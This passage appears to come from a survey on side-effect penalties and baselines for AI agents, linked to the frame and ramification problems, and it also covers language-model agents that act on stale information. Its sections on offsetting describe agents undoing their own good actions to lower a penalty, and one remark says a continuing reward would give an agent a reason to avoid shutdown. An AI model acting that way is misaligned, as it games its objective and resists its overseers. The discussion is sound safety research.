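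The penalty therefore depends on vocabulary again, though less severely. Fridgeons and duplicate fluents no longer distort it, and one goal can protect many things that nobody listed. Turner and colleagues suggested training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using those skills as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would be penalized for anything that interfered with them, including damage that no designer had foreseen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers.

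All three measures also concern what the agent itself can do. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still fetch the object, so it has lost no ability, but shorter agents in the house can no longer reach it. Their method counts the blocked goals of other agents, weighting each one. If the weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the best plan is the one least likely to block that agent's goal. To set those probabilities, a designer would need to know a lot about what the people in the house want.

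## Baselines: what would have happened anyway

An agent's impact penalty is based on the difference between the actual state and a baseline. If a robot reaches a door and a vase is broken, the penalty should depend on whether the robot walked into the vase or a cat knocked it over while the robot was in another room. Researchers have mostly used one of three baselines, and at least one of these penalizes the robot for what the cat did.

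### Three baselines

Let s₀ be the state in which the agent starts and sₜ the actual state after t steps. Let T(s, a) be the state that follows s when the agent takes action a, and let ∅ be the no-op. If chance plays a part, the baseline is uncertain too, but a deterministic world is enough to compare the definitions. The baseline bₜ at step t is one of these:

- Starting state: bₜ = s₀.
- Inaction: b₀ = s₀, and bₜ = T(bₜ₋₁, ∅) after that.
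- Stepwise inaction: bₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, ∅).

The last two formulas differ in a single symbol. The inaction baseline continues from the previous baseline state, so it describes a world in which the agent never acted. The stepwise baseline restarts from the actual state at every step, so it leaves out only the latest action. Naiff and Goel point out in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that the inaction baseline requires reasoning about a past that did not happen, while the stepwise baseline requires only a prediction from the present.

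Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that was never switched on, which differs from an idle one. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there, as a robot does when it stands still in a doorway and blocks the way.

Suppose that only the agent causes change and that a no-op changes nothing, so that T(s, ∅) = s for every state s. The starting-state and inaction baselines are then the same at every step:

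1. At step 0, both are s₀.
2. If the inaction baseline is s₀ at step t − 1, then at step t it is T(s₀, ∅), which is s₀ again.

Classical planning makes these assumptions, which is why Klassen and colleagues could safely use the starting state.

The stepwise baseline still differs from the other two in such a world. Suppose the robot opens a closed door at step 1, does nothing for eight steps, and closes the door at step 10. The penalty counts changed fluents, and only the door changes. Under the other two baselines, the net change at step 10 is zero because the door is closed, as it was at the start. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized 1 for opening the door, because a no-op would have left it closed, and 1 for closing it, because a no-op would have left it open, for a total of 2.

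It also matters how often the penalty is applied. In an earlier report on their work, Klassen and colleagues describe someone who leaves the house door open while shopping and closes it on returning. The net change is zero, but anyone could have walked in meanwhile. They suggest measuring the distance from the starting state at every step and adding up the results. The robot's door stood open for nine steps, so this sum is nine. It would have been one if the robot had closed the door at step 2. The stepwise total is two however long the door stays open.

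Naiff and Goel describe a different scheme that penalizes the agent only for an increase in its deviation since the previous step and rewards it equally for a decrease. Without discounting, opening the door adds 1 to the penalty and closing it subtracts 1, so the total depends only on the final state.

### When somebody else changes the room

Now suppose Alice is also in the room. The robot opens the door at step 1 and leaves it open. At step 3, Alice moves the vase from the floor to the rug, which she would have done whatever the robot did. At step 5, the vase is on the rug and the door is open.

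| Baseline at step 5 | Vase | Door | Changed fluents | What would lower the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | on the floor | closed | 2 | moving the vase back, closing the door |
| Inaction | on the rug | closed | 1 | closing the door |
| Stepwise inaction | on the rug | open | 0 | nothing |

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized for what Alice did and has a reason to undo it. Naiff and Goel call this the interference problem and drop the baseline for this reason. The inaction baseline includes Alice's move, so the robot is penalized only for the open door, but at every step until it closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot was penalized for the door at step 1 and gets no further penalty for leaving it open. Moving the vase back would add a penalty of 1, and so would closing the door.

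The starting state is easy to compute, since the agent only has to remember it. The inaction baseline requires the agent to work out what Alice would have done if the robot had stood idle. If Alice moved the vase only because of a draught from the door the robot opened, then the vase is still on the floor in the baseline, and the robot is penalized for the move as well. The longer the agent has been running, the more of these guesses the baseline contains.

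Some environments also amplify small disturbances. A robot that moves about may alter the weather weeks later, so the actual state will end up very different from what it would have been had the robot stood still. Lindner and colleagues argue that every ordinary action then incurs a large penalty under either inaction baseline. The agent does nothing if λ is high, but a λ low enough to let it move may make the penalty too small to deter real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish such damage from a change in the weather. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more of the consequences of taking a step.

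### Exogenous events in the logics

The law of inertia must also account for changes caused by Alice and the weather. In the basic situation calculus, the notation that uses result(a, s), only named actions change anything. Brachman and Levesque list a related limit, which is that one can state what would be true if an action occurred, but not that an action has occurred or will occur.

McDermott's *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning about Processes and Plans* uses a scene from melodrama to illustrate the problem. Nell is tied to the railway tracks, a train is coming, and Dudley can save her. If Dudley does nothing, no named action takes place, so a program that reasons by inertia may conclude that Nell will stay alive without his help. The program may also loop forever. Once it predicts a rescue, it no longer predicts Nell's death, so it cancels the rescue as unnecessary and then predicts her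 death again.

McDermott wanted a logic that could express "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her". That sentence describes an inaction baseline, which is what would happen if Dudley, the rescuer, did nothing. The program must keep this baseline separate from what it expects to happen, because the difference between the two is Dudley's reason for acting.

#### Natural actions

*Natural actions, concurrency and continuous time in the situation calculus* (Reiter, 1996) dealt with such cases by adding natural actions, which no agent chooses, such as an object hitting the floor. A natural action must occur at the time the laws of physics predict, unless an earlier action prevents it.

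This requires actions to have times. In *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a chapter of Reiter's 2001 book, every action includes the time at which it occurs, and a process is a fluent that one instantaneous action starts and another ends. For example, a walk from A to B is under way from startWalk until endWalk. One action can also make another possible at the same instant, as when cutting a string allows the weight on it to start falling.

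Take a vase v that is travelling along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end at time 3. A successor state axiom for its ride, in the same style, is:

Riding(v, result(a, s)) ↔
∃t (a = place(v, t))
∨ (Riding(v, s) ∧ ¬∃t (a = take(v, t) ∨ a = fall(v, t)))

The vase is riding on the belt after an action if the action put it there, or if it was already riding and the action was neither its removal nor its fall. The part after the "or" still expresses inertia, but here it preserves a motion rather than a position. The axiom for Broken has an added clause for the fall. The theory excludes a history in which nobody touches the vase and it is still riding at time 5, because that history breaks the rule about natural actions. If the robot takes the vase off at time 1, the fall is no longer possible, so the rule does not require it.

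The law of inertia did not have to change to cover natural actions; the theory just has a longer list of things that can happen. In the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997), Reiter listed natural actions (his examples were falling objects, colliding balls and bus schedules) among the extensions for which the basic solution to the frame problem suffices.

#### The event calculus

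Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot had already published another approach, the event calculus, in 1986. It begins with a list of events and their times, and its central rule is:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

Fluent f holds at time t₂ if an earlier event made it true and no event in between made it false. f is "clipped" if an event in between did make it false. The rule is the same whether the robot, Alice or the wind causes the event.

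A default supplies the negative facts. It assumes that events have no effects beyond those in the theory, and that no events happened beyond those on the list. If the second assumption is false, a theory may describe the effects of a gust of wind perfectly and still predict an unbroken vase, because the gust was not on the list.

A list of timed events also offers a way to compute all three baselines. The starting-state baseline is what held at time 0. The inaction baseline is what holds at time t once all the agent's actions are deleted, and the stepwise baseline is what holds once only the latest one is deleted. Deleting actions is not always enough. If the robot rescued the vase, the list contains no fall. Deleting the rescue makes the fall possible again, and Reiter's rule then adds it to the history. People's reactions to the robot would also need to be recomputed, but no law of physics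 predicts them.

An agent with an inaction baseline depends on the law of inertia, or a learned substitute, to calculate the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. Its effects are measured as changes from that state.

### Two vases and two ways to lose one

An agent is offsetting when it tries to undo the outcomes of its own earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues gave one example in which offsetting does harm and another in which it helps.

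In the harmful case, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and without the robot the vase would fall and break. In the useful case, a robot going shopping has to open the front door, and wind through the open door can knock over a vase inside.

The table compares the total penalty in the two cases over an episode of ten steps, before multiplying by λ. The penalty counts two fluents in each case. One is whether the vase is whole. The other is whether the vase is on the belt or, in the house case, whether the door is open. At step 1, the robot takes the vase off the belt or opens the door. At step 2, it can undo this by returning the vase to the point on the belt that it would have reached by then, or by closing the door. At step 3, a vase on the belt falls off, and a vase in a house with an open door blows over.

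| Case | What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | keeps the vase off | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Belt | puts the vase back | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| House | leaves the door open | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| House | closes the door | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the inaction baseline, the vase from the belt is broken from step 3 onward. If the robot keeps the vase safe, the state differs from the baseline in one fluent at every step, and the robot receives a penalty of 10. If it collects its reward and then puts the vase back, the vase breaks as it would have anyway, and the penalty is only 1. In the house, the door is closed and the vase is whole under the same baseline, so the robot has good reason to close the door behind it.

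Under the stepwise baseline, putting the vase back adds a second unit of penalty, so the robot leaves it where it is safe. But closing the door also adds a second unit. When the wind knocks the vase over at step 3, the robot receives no penalty, because the door was already open and the vase would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing at that step. One refinement penalizes the robot for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this penalty is the same whether or not the robot closes the door afterwards.

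In both cases, the penalty for undoing is 1 under the inaction baseline and 2 under the stepwise baseline. With either baseline, one of the vases breaks. The starting-state baseline happens to save both because they are whole at the start, but it would also make the robot work against Alice.

Lindner and colleagues trace the harmful kind of offsetting to how designers write rewards. A designer rewards an event that marks the task as done, such as the vase leaving the belt. The purpose of the task is a consequence of that event, an unbroken vase, which the designer usually doesn't reward separately. The penalty then counts the unbroken vase as another deviation from the baseline. The open door is different because it is only a means of getting to the shop. They conclude that an agent should undo the means it used but keep the consequences of the task, and that no existing baseline separates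 the two. It is hard to see how a baseline could do so alone, since the difference depends on what the task is for.

#### Attempts at a repair

Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. A robot that put the vase back would then lose its reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no state that counts as completion, because the reward arrives bit by bit. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

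Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. It would have a reason to close the door before the period ends but no reason to reverse something it did long ago. They think old changes are the dangerous ones to undo, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them. If a robot built a footbridge last year, for example, people may have moved house because of it. But in both cases above, the robot can undo its action one step later, so any period long enough for it to close the door is also long enough for it to put the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel suggest that even undesirable offsetting may not be too bad in the short term, though in this case it would still break the vase.

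### Offsetting and the Yale shooting problem

Offsetting has much in common with the Yale shooting problem, in which a theory that minimizes abnormal changes allows an outcome where the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Klassen and colleagues note a more general parallel: solutions to the frame problem minimized change, and avoiding side effects sometimes involves minimization too. The closer comparison that follows is an argument about how the two problems work and is not evidence that one influenced the other.

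In each, the criterion applies to the whole history, so it can favor a change only because that change avoids others later. Nobody would expect a gun to unload while people stand about, but if it does, Fred need not die. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt is pointless in itself, but it removes the deviation from the baseline at every later step.

Both remedies make the comparison local in time. Shoham's preference for late changes rules out the unloading at the wait, so Fred's later survival can't offset it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot at the step when it puts the vase back and gives no credit for the steps that follow. But Shoham's preference can place a change later than the evidence supports, and in the house, the stepwise total leaves out the vase that closing the door would save.

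The match is not exact. In the Yale shooting problem, one abnormality replaces another, so the two histories tie and the theory doesn't settle whether Fred dies. But in the belt example, putting the vase back lowers the total penalty by nine. Shoham's ordering also counts one early abnormality as worse than any number of later ones, whereas an agent adds up the penalties from every step and will accept one now to avoid two later.

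Despite this likeness, the two kinds of minimization have different purposes. A logician minimizes abnormality to choose among descriptions of the same events. Choosing the history in which the gun unloads does not unload any gun, so the worst result is a false belief, which a look at Fred would correct. An agent acts to lower its own penalty, so a bad criterion leads to a broken vase. Seeing the pieces on the floor does not correct the agent, because the vase is also broken in the inaction baseline.

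### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as safe. That is usually right for a cleaning robot, but in an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a highway, and the car will probably crash if the agent does nothing. In Naiff and Goel's version, the car is at the start of a curve.

Suppose that a no-op leaves the steering wheel where it is, and that one step is long enough for the car to leave the road. The stepwise baseline is then a wreck. What this does to the agent depends on the deviation measure:

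- If the penalty counts changed fluents, steering round the curve costs as much as all the differences between a working car and a wreck.
- Attainable utility preservation also penalizes steering. An agent whose car is still on the road can achieve far more than one in a wreck, and this measure counts gains as well as losses.
- Relative reachability ignores gains, so steering costs nothing. But wrecking the car in some other way may cost nothing either, because the car in the baseline is a wreck already.

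The inaction baseline does not include a crash if the agent started in a parked car. It does if a human hands over the controls at full speed, because the car would then crash if the agent never acted. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, which for a car might mean slowing down and pulling over. They add that writing such policies takes time and is not always possible, and that impact penalties cannot be used for continuous control until somebody solves this problem.

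Inaction can also do harm by letting something bad continue. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built small grid worlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a large water vat to save a child inside. Their agent earned reward only for reaching a goal square quickly. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped in it stood on the shortest route, and an agent without a side-effect penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. It did so only because the vat was in its way, and when the vat stood off the route it freed nobody. With the penalty, the rescue rate in the original layout fell to 0.3%, because the agent left the vat alone, as the penalty was meant to ensure, and the person stayed trapped. Adding a reward based on how the agent would fare in the trapped person's place raised the rate to 99.8% with the penalty still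 in force.

Under any of the three baselines, the agent incurs no penalty for failing to rescue someone. A person who is trapped at the start, and would stay trapped if the agent did nothing, is also trapped in the baseline. Asimov's First Law also covers harm through inaction, but a penalty for deviating from inaction does not include such harm.

### Acting on old observations

An agent must also assume something about what others have done since it last looked. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that language-model agents by default "assume a stationary context". In logical terms, they apply inertia to everything they have seen, however long ago.

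Cheng and colleagues wrote four sample conversations for each of 76 scenarios, used GPT-4o to generate more like them, and kept 1,864 after filtering. Each conversation ends with a user asking something that an earlier lookup might already answer. The researchers varied how much time had passed since the lookup and asked people whether the agent should look again. The right choice depends on the subject, since a share price goes out of date in seconds while the Earth's radius stays the same. Without timestamps, the models' choices matched people's about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, the best model scored below 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The models sometimes relied on outdated answers and sometimes repeated lookups unnecessarily.

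#### Changes that nobody announces

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when a value changes after the agent has seen it but before the agent uses it. In one task, the location of a clinic appointment changed before the agent booked it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 bookings when it received no further information, in only 2 when it received a reminder to check and a link to the source, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

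The same model did much better at approving insurance claims. The reimbursement limit changed halfway through, and Opus 5 looked up the policy again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, or nine when the current policy was shown again before approval. The instructions may explain part of the difference between the tasks, since the insurance task mentioned the policy in force at approval and the clinic task gave no such hint. Kadu and colleagues also caution that a failed booking does not show that the agent ignored a change it knew about, because nothing had announced the change. An agent can reasonably presume that a clinic hasn't moved, but it is less reasonable to book without checking when the page links to the answer.

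Memory that lasts between sessions adds to the risk. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a friend back for dinner and stores the friend's payment address, which it looked up by phone number. Later the number passes to somebody else. When the user makes the same request again, the assistant uses the stored address without repeating the lookup and pays a stranger.

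In one experiment, agents worked through series of six sessions in which the data was silently altered after the third. As a control, they did the same tasks with unaltered data. For an agent that reused its stored notes, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 18.4% when the data had changed. It also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as misdirected payments, compared with one by an agent that had no memory and had to work everything out afresh.

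#### Changes that the agent could have noticed

Agents also miss changes when they have evidence of them. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models revise a stored belief when later information makes it out of date. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often retrieved the newer information without acting on it. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment whose workings change partway through. They gave identical assessments before and after the change in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6%. The paper suggests that agents settle early on an incomplete account of how the environment works, so they miss changes in factors they had overlooked. A default assumption about persistence cannot supply causes that are missing from the agent's account.

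*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) lists "stale-state execution" as one of three recurring errors in tasks where, for instance, the price of a flight changes while the agent is buying the cheapest ticket. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 35.39% of the tasks. That model is no longer among the strongest, and the score also reflects how hard it is to make a new plan after noticing the change.

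Sometimes the agent can know in advance when a fact will stop being true. A temporary download link works until a stated time, so inertia holds only until then. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents links and passwords that expire, and the best model succeeded in 77.8% of runs. This score is a poor measure of how agents handle expiry, because they could also fail by altering a character in the link. Telling a model what had gone wrong and letting it retry helped with altered text but not with lateness, because an agent that learns it waited too long still has no valid link.

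#### Checking before acting

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each answer with the facts from which the agent derived it. Before reusing the answer, the software checks those facts against the live data, and if any has changed, the agent starts again. STRIPS kept similar records of which formulas a conclusion depended on, but needed them only when its own actions changed something. With this check, accuracy on altered data was 70.6%, compared with 68.9% for the agent without memory, and each success cost about a quarter less. Wrong-target actions fell from 143 to one.

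To save time, some of the checks cover only the top entries in a long list, such as the three most-played songs. If a song from far down the list jumps to the top, the check can miss it, and the agent keeps relying on its old answer.

An impact penalty would not have stopped the payment to the stranger. The agent predicted that the money would reach the friend, as the user had asked, so by its own calculation there was no side effect to penalize.

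## Indirect effects and incomplete models

An agent can mispredict the results of its own actions even when nobody else changes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot's rule for moving cups doesn't mention spoons, so a robot that relies on inertia still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard.

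The spoon's movement is a ramification, an indirect effect of an action. The ramification problem is how to derive such effects without listing them all under every action. The list for moving a cup would have to include spoons, tea and anything else a cup can hold, and it would have to be repeated for every other action that moves the cup, such as carrying its tray.

### Which facts obey inertia

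A shorter alternative to a list is the general law that whatever is in a container is where the container is, but this law conflicts with inertia. Before the move, the spoon is in the cup and both are in the cupboard. Once the cup is on the table, the spoon cannot be both in the cup and in the cupboard. It either moved with the cup or left the cup and stayed in the cupboard. Each possibility changes one fact about the spoon, so minimizing change does not determine which happened, just as it did not determine whether Fred died.

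The usual remedy is to apply inertia only to basic fluents and derive the others from them. Lifschitz did this in *Frames in the space of situations*, where the default covers only fluents in a chosen "frame". Suppose the frame includes the cup's location and the fact that the spoon is in the cup, but not the spoon's location. After the cup moves to the table, the spoon is still in the cup by inertia, and the law that a cup's contents are where the cup is implies that the spoon is on the table.

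However, a fixed division is too rigid, because the spoon's location should obey inertia when the spoon lies on the table by itself. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* describes how Kartha and Lifschitz therefore used three classes: frame fluents, non-frame fluents, and frame fluents that an action can release from inertia. For example, moving the cup could release the location of the spoon inside it.

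Causal rules offer another solution. A causal rule works in one direction only, such as "if x is in c and c is at p, this causes x to be at p". One standard definition tests a proposed new state in three steps:

1. Take the direct effects of the action.
2. Add every fact that the old state and the proposed state have in common.
3. Apply the causal rules until they produce nothing new.

The proposed state is possible only if it matches the result exactly. If the spoon moved with the cup, the direct effect is that the cup is on the table, and the shared fact is that the spoon is in the cup. The rule then puts the spoon on the table, so the test succeeds. If the spoon stayed in the cupboard, the shared fact is that it is in the cupboard. No rule produces the fact that it is no longer in the cup, so the test fails. A loose spoon needs no special treatment, because the rule does not apply to it.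 Prokopenko and Peppas accordingly asked when it is still useful to separate inertial from non-inertial fluents in a language where one fact can cause another.

### One move, five changes

A penalty that counts changed fluents also depends on which facts are basic. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, use a world of blocks in which a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Suppose block A is on block B, and B is on the table. The robot takes A off and puts it on the table, which changes five facts:

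- A is no longer on B.
- A is on the table.
- B is clear.
- A is stable.
- B is stable.

Painting a block changes only its colour. A plain count of changes penalizes moving block A five times as much as painting it, because the vocabulary has more words for stacking than for colour.

The designer could penalize only changes to basic fluents, which leaves the first two items. A logic loses nothing by leaving derived fluents out of the default, because the program still computes their values. But if the penalty omits them, the agent can change them freely, even though they may be what people care about. If a switch is basic and the light it controls is derived, turning off the light carries the same penalty in an empty cupboard as in an operating theatre. Relative reachability avoids the double counting without this loss, but it needs an accurate account of what each action does.

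### Effects that the model leaves out

An agent computes its penalty from the effects it predicts. If its model applies inertia wherever it has no effect statement, the agent predicts no change where the model omits an effect, and expects no penalty for that effect.

Suppose the rug lies in front of the door with the vase standing on it, and the robot has to pull the rug aside. It can pull at once and reach the door in four steps, or first lift the vase onto the floor and arrive in six. As before, arriving earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the robot is penalized λ for each changed fluent on arrival. Pulling the rug at once carries the vase along and breaks it, but the robot's model includes only the rug's movement as an effect of pulling. By inertia, the model predicts that the rug will slide out from under the vase and leave it standing.

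| Plan | Changes the robot predicts | Changes that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the rug at once | 2: robot, rug | 4: robot, rug, vase moved, vase broken |
| Lift the vase off first | 3: robot, rug, vase moved | 3: robot, rug, vase moved |

With an accurate model, the robot would compare 0.9⁴ × (1 − 4λ) for pulling at once with 0.9⁶ × (1 − 3λ) for lifting the vase off first, and it would lift the vase first for any λ between about 0.12 and 0.33. With the incomplete model, the value for pulling at once becomes 0.9⁴ × (1 − 2λ). Pulling at once then looks better for every λ below 0.5, and above 0.5 the robot does nothing, so no value of λ leads it to move the vase first. The penalty even counts against lifting the vase, because the robot predicts that change but not the breakage it would prevent.

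Relative reachability fails here too, because the robot's model implies that it can still reach every state with a whole vase after pulling the rug. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by excluding ramifications.

A robot that learns from experience could discover the missing effect by breaking a vase and observing the result. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, argues that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all need such a learning period, which is a problem. What an agent learns in a training environment may not carry over to the real world, and if it learns in the real world, nothing prevents it from doing serious damage along the way. The paper offers no experiments to support this, only arguments, but the rug example fits its description, since the robot breaks a vase while learning.

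#### Gaps in the model and gaps in the goal

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), define a side effect as a change in the real world, so a change counts even if the model fails to predict it. They distinguish several ways a goal can be incomplete. The model may be unable to represent the damage, or it may represent the damage but treat it as impossible. In the second case, adding "the vase is whole" to the goal would not help, because the planner would still accept a plan to pull the rug.

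Models learned from data could have far larger vocabularies than handwritten planning problems. They might include facts that the person setting the goal never considered, and a planner could then try to leave those facts unchanged. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to train models on more effects than any one objective requires.

Saisubramanian and colleagues trace side effects to incomplete knowledge in general. They name the ramification problem as one source of it, along with the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. They give three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect beforehand:

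- Side effects are hard to identify in advance.
- The agent may work in a different setting from the one in which its designers tested it.
- People's preferences vary and are hard to encode.

In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor after misclassifying it as dust. This problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. In Boston, seagulls standing in the street stopped self-driving cars. The cars' rule against hitting obstacles was good, but their model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving.

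Another of their examples, a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks pedestrians, needs a different remedy from these cases. The car might predict the splash perfectly but have no information that people mind being soaked. A penalty on change could help there, because it applies even to changes that nobody has evaluated. It could not help the vacuum cleaner, which did not recognize the hair. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that methods based on a baseline rely heavily on the agent's description of the world, which may include only what its task requires.

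One alternative they describe is "environment shaping", in which a person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the agent does less damage. Alice could put the vase on a shelf before the robot starts. The robot then doesn't need a better model, but Alice has to foresee the accident and be able to rearrange the room.

### Dennett's three robots

A robot cannot avoid the dangers of an incomplete model by trying to work out every consequence before it acts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that shows why. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 reasons that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out, and it acts at once. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along.

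Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarizes what happens to the first robot's successors. The second robot tries to deduce all the implications of pulling the wagon and is still doing so when the bomb explodes. The designers build the third to ignore irrelevant implications, but there are many, and it is still identifying them when the bomb explodes again.

Causal rules help somewhat with the second and third robots' difficulty. A program can start from the facts that an action changed and follow only the rules those facts trigger, so it never has to consider the colour of the walls. But this procedure cannot detect a missing rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a robot could safely assume the rest of the world is unchanged only after revising every belief its action affected, and that it is unclear how the robot could know it had done so. Fodor compared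 this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

The "sleeping dog" strategy deliberately limits a robot's search to what matters for its goal. A robot using it to make tea would ignore the possibility of a spoon in the cup, because its goal does not involve a spoon. This sensibly saves effort when making tea, but it tends to miss side effects, which are by definition changes that the goal does not call for. R1 failed at its own task, which its designers could hardly overlook, but the robot that pulls the rug reaches the door and earns its full reward, while its own calculation shows no damage.

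### When every action changes everything

A very accurate model creates the opposite problem, because a robot that foresees how its steps will alter the weather may do nothing at all. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this difficulty is general, because every action or inaction changes the arrangement of particles, and the differences compound over time.

How much this matters depends on which actions cause the changes. Lindner and colleagues call an action typical if an agent uses it for many tasks, such as moving about. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, reduces the agent's usefulness much less than sensitivity to a typical one.

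#### Coarser descriptions

One reply from Armstrong and Levinstein is to describe the world only by their long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and ignore all other differences. It then does not matter if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. The list cannot include the AI's own electricity consumption, which would directly reveal whether the AI was on, but it could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

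Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this. A coarse description doesn't make a chaotic world less sensitive to small changes, and some of the results, such as the weather, are visible even in that description. An advanced AI might also change its own description of the world to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how detailed it is.

A comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a reduced-impact AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the effects of its own existence and force the world back onto its original course. The agent would gain nothing from this kind of offsetting under the stepwise baseline.

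#### Probabilities instead of single histories

Armstrong and Levinstein's other reply is to compare probabilities. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that this vote decides it. Comparing a single history with the AI to a single history without it shows a large impact, since a different candidate wins. But in an election that close, many minor events could have changed the result.

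Let A be the event that Alice wins and X, as before, the event that someone switches the AI on. If nobody could foresee the effect of the apricots, P(A | X) and P(A | not X) might both be 0.5, so the difference would be 0. If the AI knew apricots would win the voter over, P(A | X) might be 0.9, and the difference of 0.4 would count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the AI's limited foresight as useful because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

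Lindner and colleagues recommend a similar comparison that averages over all disturbances from outside the agent. Birds and passing cars also disturb the air, so the probabilities of next month's weather should be almost the same whether or not a robot crosses the room. As of 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that implemented the idea.

The rug example shows a weakness in this remedy. A robot with no rule about rugs and vases gives a broken vase the same low probability whether or not it pulls the rug, so the difference is 0, as it is for the election. The formula uses only this difference, so it treats the two cases alike, even though the robot's probabilities for the election are reasonable and its probability of a broken vase after pulling the rug is far too low.

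To avoid relying only on the AI's own foresight, Armstrong and Levinstein also considered having the AI estimate what an ideal reasoner could detect from evidence gathered perhaps fifty years later. Such a reasoner might always be able to tell that the AI had been on, so they measure how large a random sample of the evidence the reasoner would need. A larger sample means a lower impact, so the penalty should fall as the sample grows, but their formula uses the sample size itself as the penalty. Even with that corrected, the AI has to estimate the ideal reasoner's conclusions with its own incomplete model.

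### Delayed effects

Some effects are easy to predict but take time to appear. Schimpf and Fluri give the example of a vase dropped from a skyscraper, which breaks a few seconds later. Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that drops it gets no penalty for the breakage, just as it got none when the wind blew over the vase in the house.

A rollout corrects this by simulating the future. The agent starts one simulation from the state after its action and another from the state after a no-op, runs both forward for several steps, and compares them at each step. The vase breaks in the first simulation and not in the second, so the robot is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

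The simulations also need a policy for the agent to follow after the first step. Turner and colleagues had the agent do nothing further. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent could then plan a jump but not its landing, and would be penalized for a fall it never intended to take. They suggest using a different policy, such as the agent's current one. This would also help with the open front door, since a robot that was going to close the door would predict an unbroken vase. However, the penalty would then depend on the policy it is supposed to shape, and training would change both together.

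Errors in a simulation accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a hundred-step simulation is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Schimpf and Fluri call proper rollouts impossible, because agents see only part of the world and uncertainty grows with every step. They think this affects the future-task method most, because it has to simulate an idle agent from the beginning. "Impossible" is too strong for a falling vase, where the simulation has to cover only a few seconds. It is more plausible for another of their examples, the debris left in orbit when someone shoots down a satellite.

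Gaps in the model also carry over into a rollout. If the model has no rule that makes unsupported objects fall, such as one using Reiter's natural actions, inertia keeps the vase hanging in the air until the simulation ends.

### What language-model agents know about their tools

Language models do not work from a written list of effects, so researchers have to test what changes the models predict from an action. Handa and colleagues gave models descriptions of eight planning worlds and asked what would be true after up to 19 actions. When the researchers added derived facts such as "stable" and asked for full answers, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview got 18.4% right. GPT-4o often left out the derived facts, even though the description defined them.

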